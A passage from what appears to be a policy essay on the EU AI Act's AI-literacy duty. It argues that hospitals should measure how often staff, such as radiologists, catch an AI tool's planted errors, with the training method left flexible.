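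The best argument for flexible duties is that nobody knows which programme to prescribe. No experiment has established, for example, how often radiologists need practice on AI errors. If lawmakers had required a yearly online course for everyone, they might have spread the kind of security training that had no detectable benefit at UC San Diego Health. The course would then have been hard to replace, because departments and training companies would have built their work around the legal minimum.

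Flexibility also matters because Article 4 covers many jobs. In the Commission's example, a person who uses ChatGPT to draft advertisements should know that it can invent facts. Requiring her employer to plant errors in her work every six months would be excessive. Even a hospital might benefit more from fixing a bad display than from meeting a training quota.

But flexibility lets an employer choose the cheapest measure that looks respectable. The example programme for 12 radiologists takes 281 staff hours in its first year, while a 15-minute video for the same team takes three. If regulators accept either and nobody counts the errors that staff miss, a manager with a tight budget has good reason to choose the video. That choice harms patients, who cannot see what training their radiologist had.

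Airlines are also tempted to save money on training, but regulators still require pilots to pass recurrent checks, which test whether they can handle an engine failure before one causes a crash. It is hard to see why a hospital should wait for a missed tumour to find out whether its staff can handle a software failure.

The better compromise is to require measurement of staff performance and leave the training flexible. For high-risk tools, a rule could require hospitals to measure how many of the tool's errors staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject, at regular intervals and after major updates. Each hospital could then decide whether to improve its results through drills, a different display or a smaller caseload. This would avoid making an ineffective course compulsory and would give lawmakers data they currently lack.

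Such a rule should apply to teams, because a test with 20 errors is too short to judge one radiologist fairly. Small hospitals would need to pool their results. At first, the rule should require hospitals to report their results but set no pass mark, because nobody yet knows what catch rate is achievable, and a hospital under pressure to reach 80% could plant easier errors.

The EU could move in this direction without another change to the law. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish practical examples for Article 4, and requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives. The Act also extends the Commission's planned guidelines to cover Article 26. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among those planned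 for 2026. These could explain that "competence" means catching the tool's errors while accepting its correct output, and suggest planted errors as one way to test for it. The guidelines would not be legally binding on hospitals, but member states must take them into account when setting penalties.
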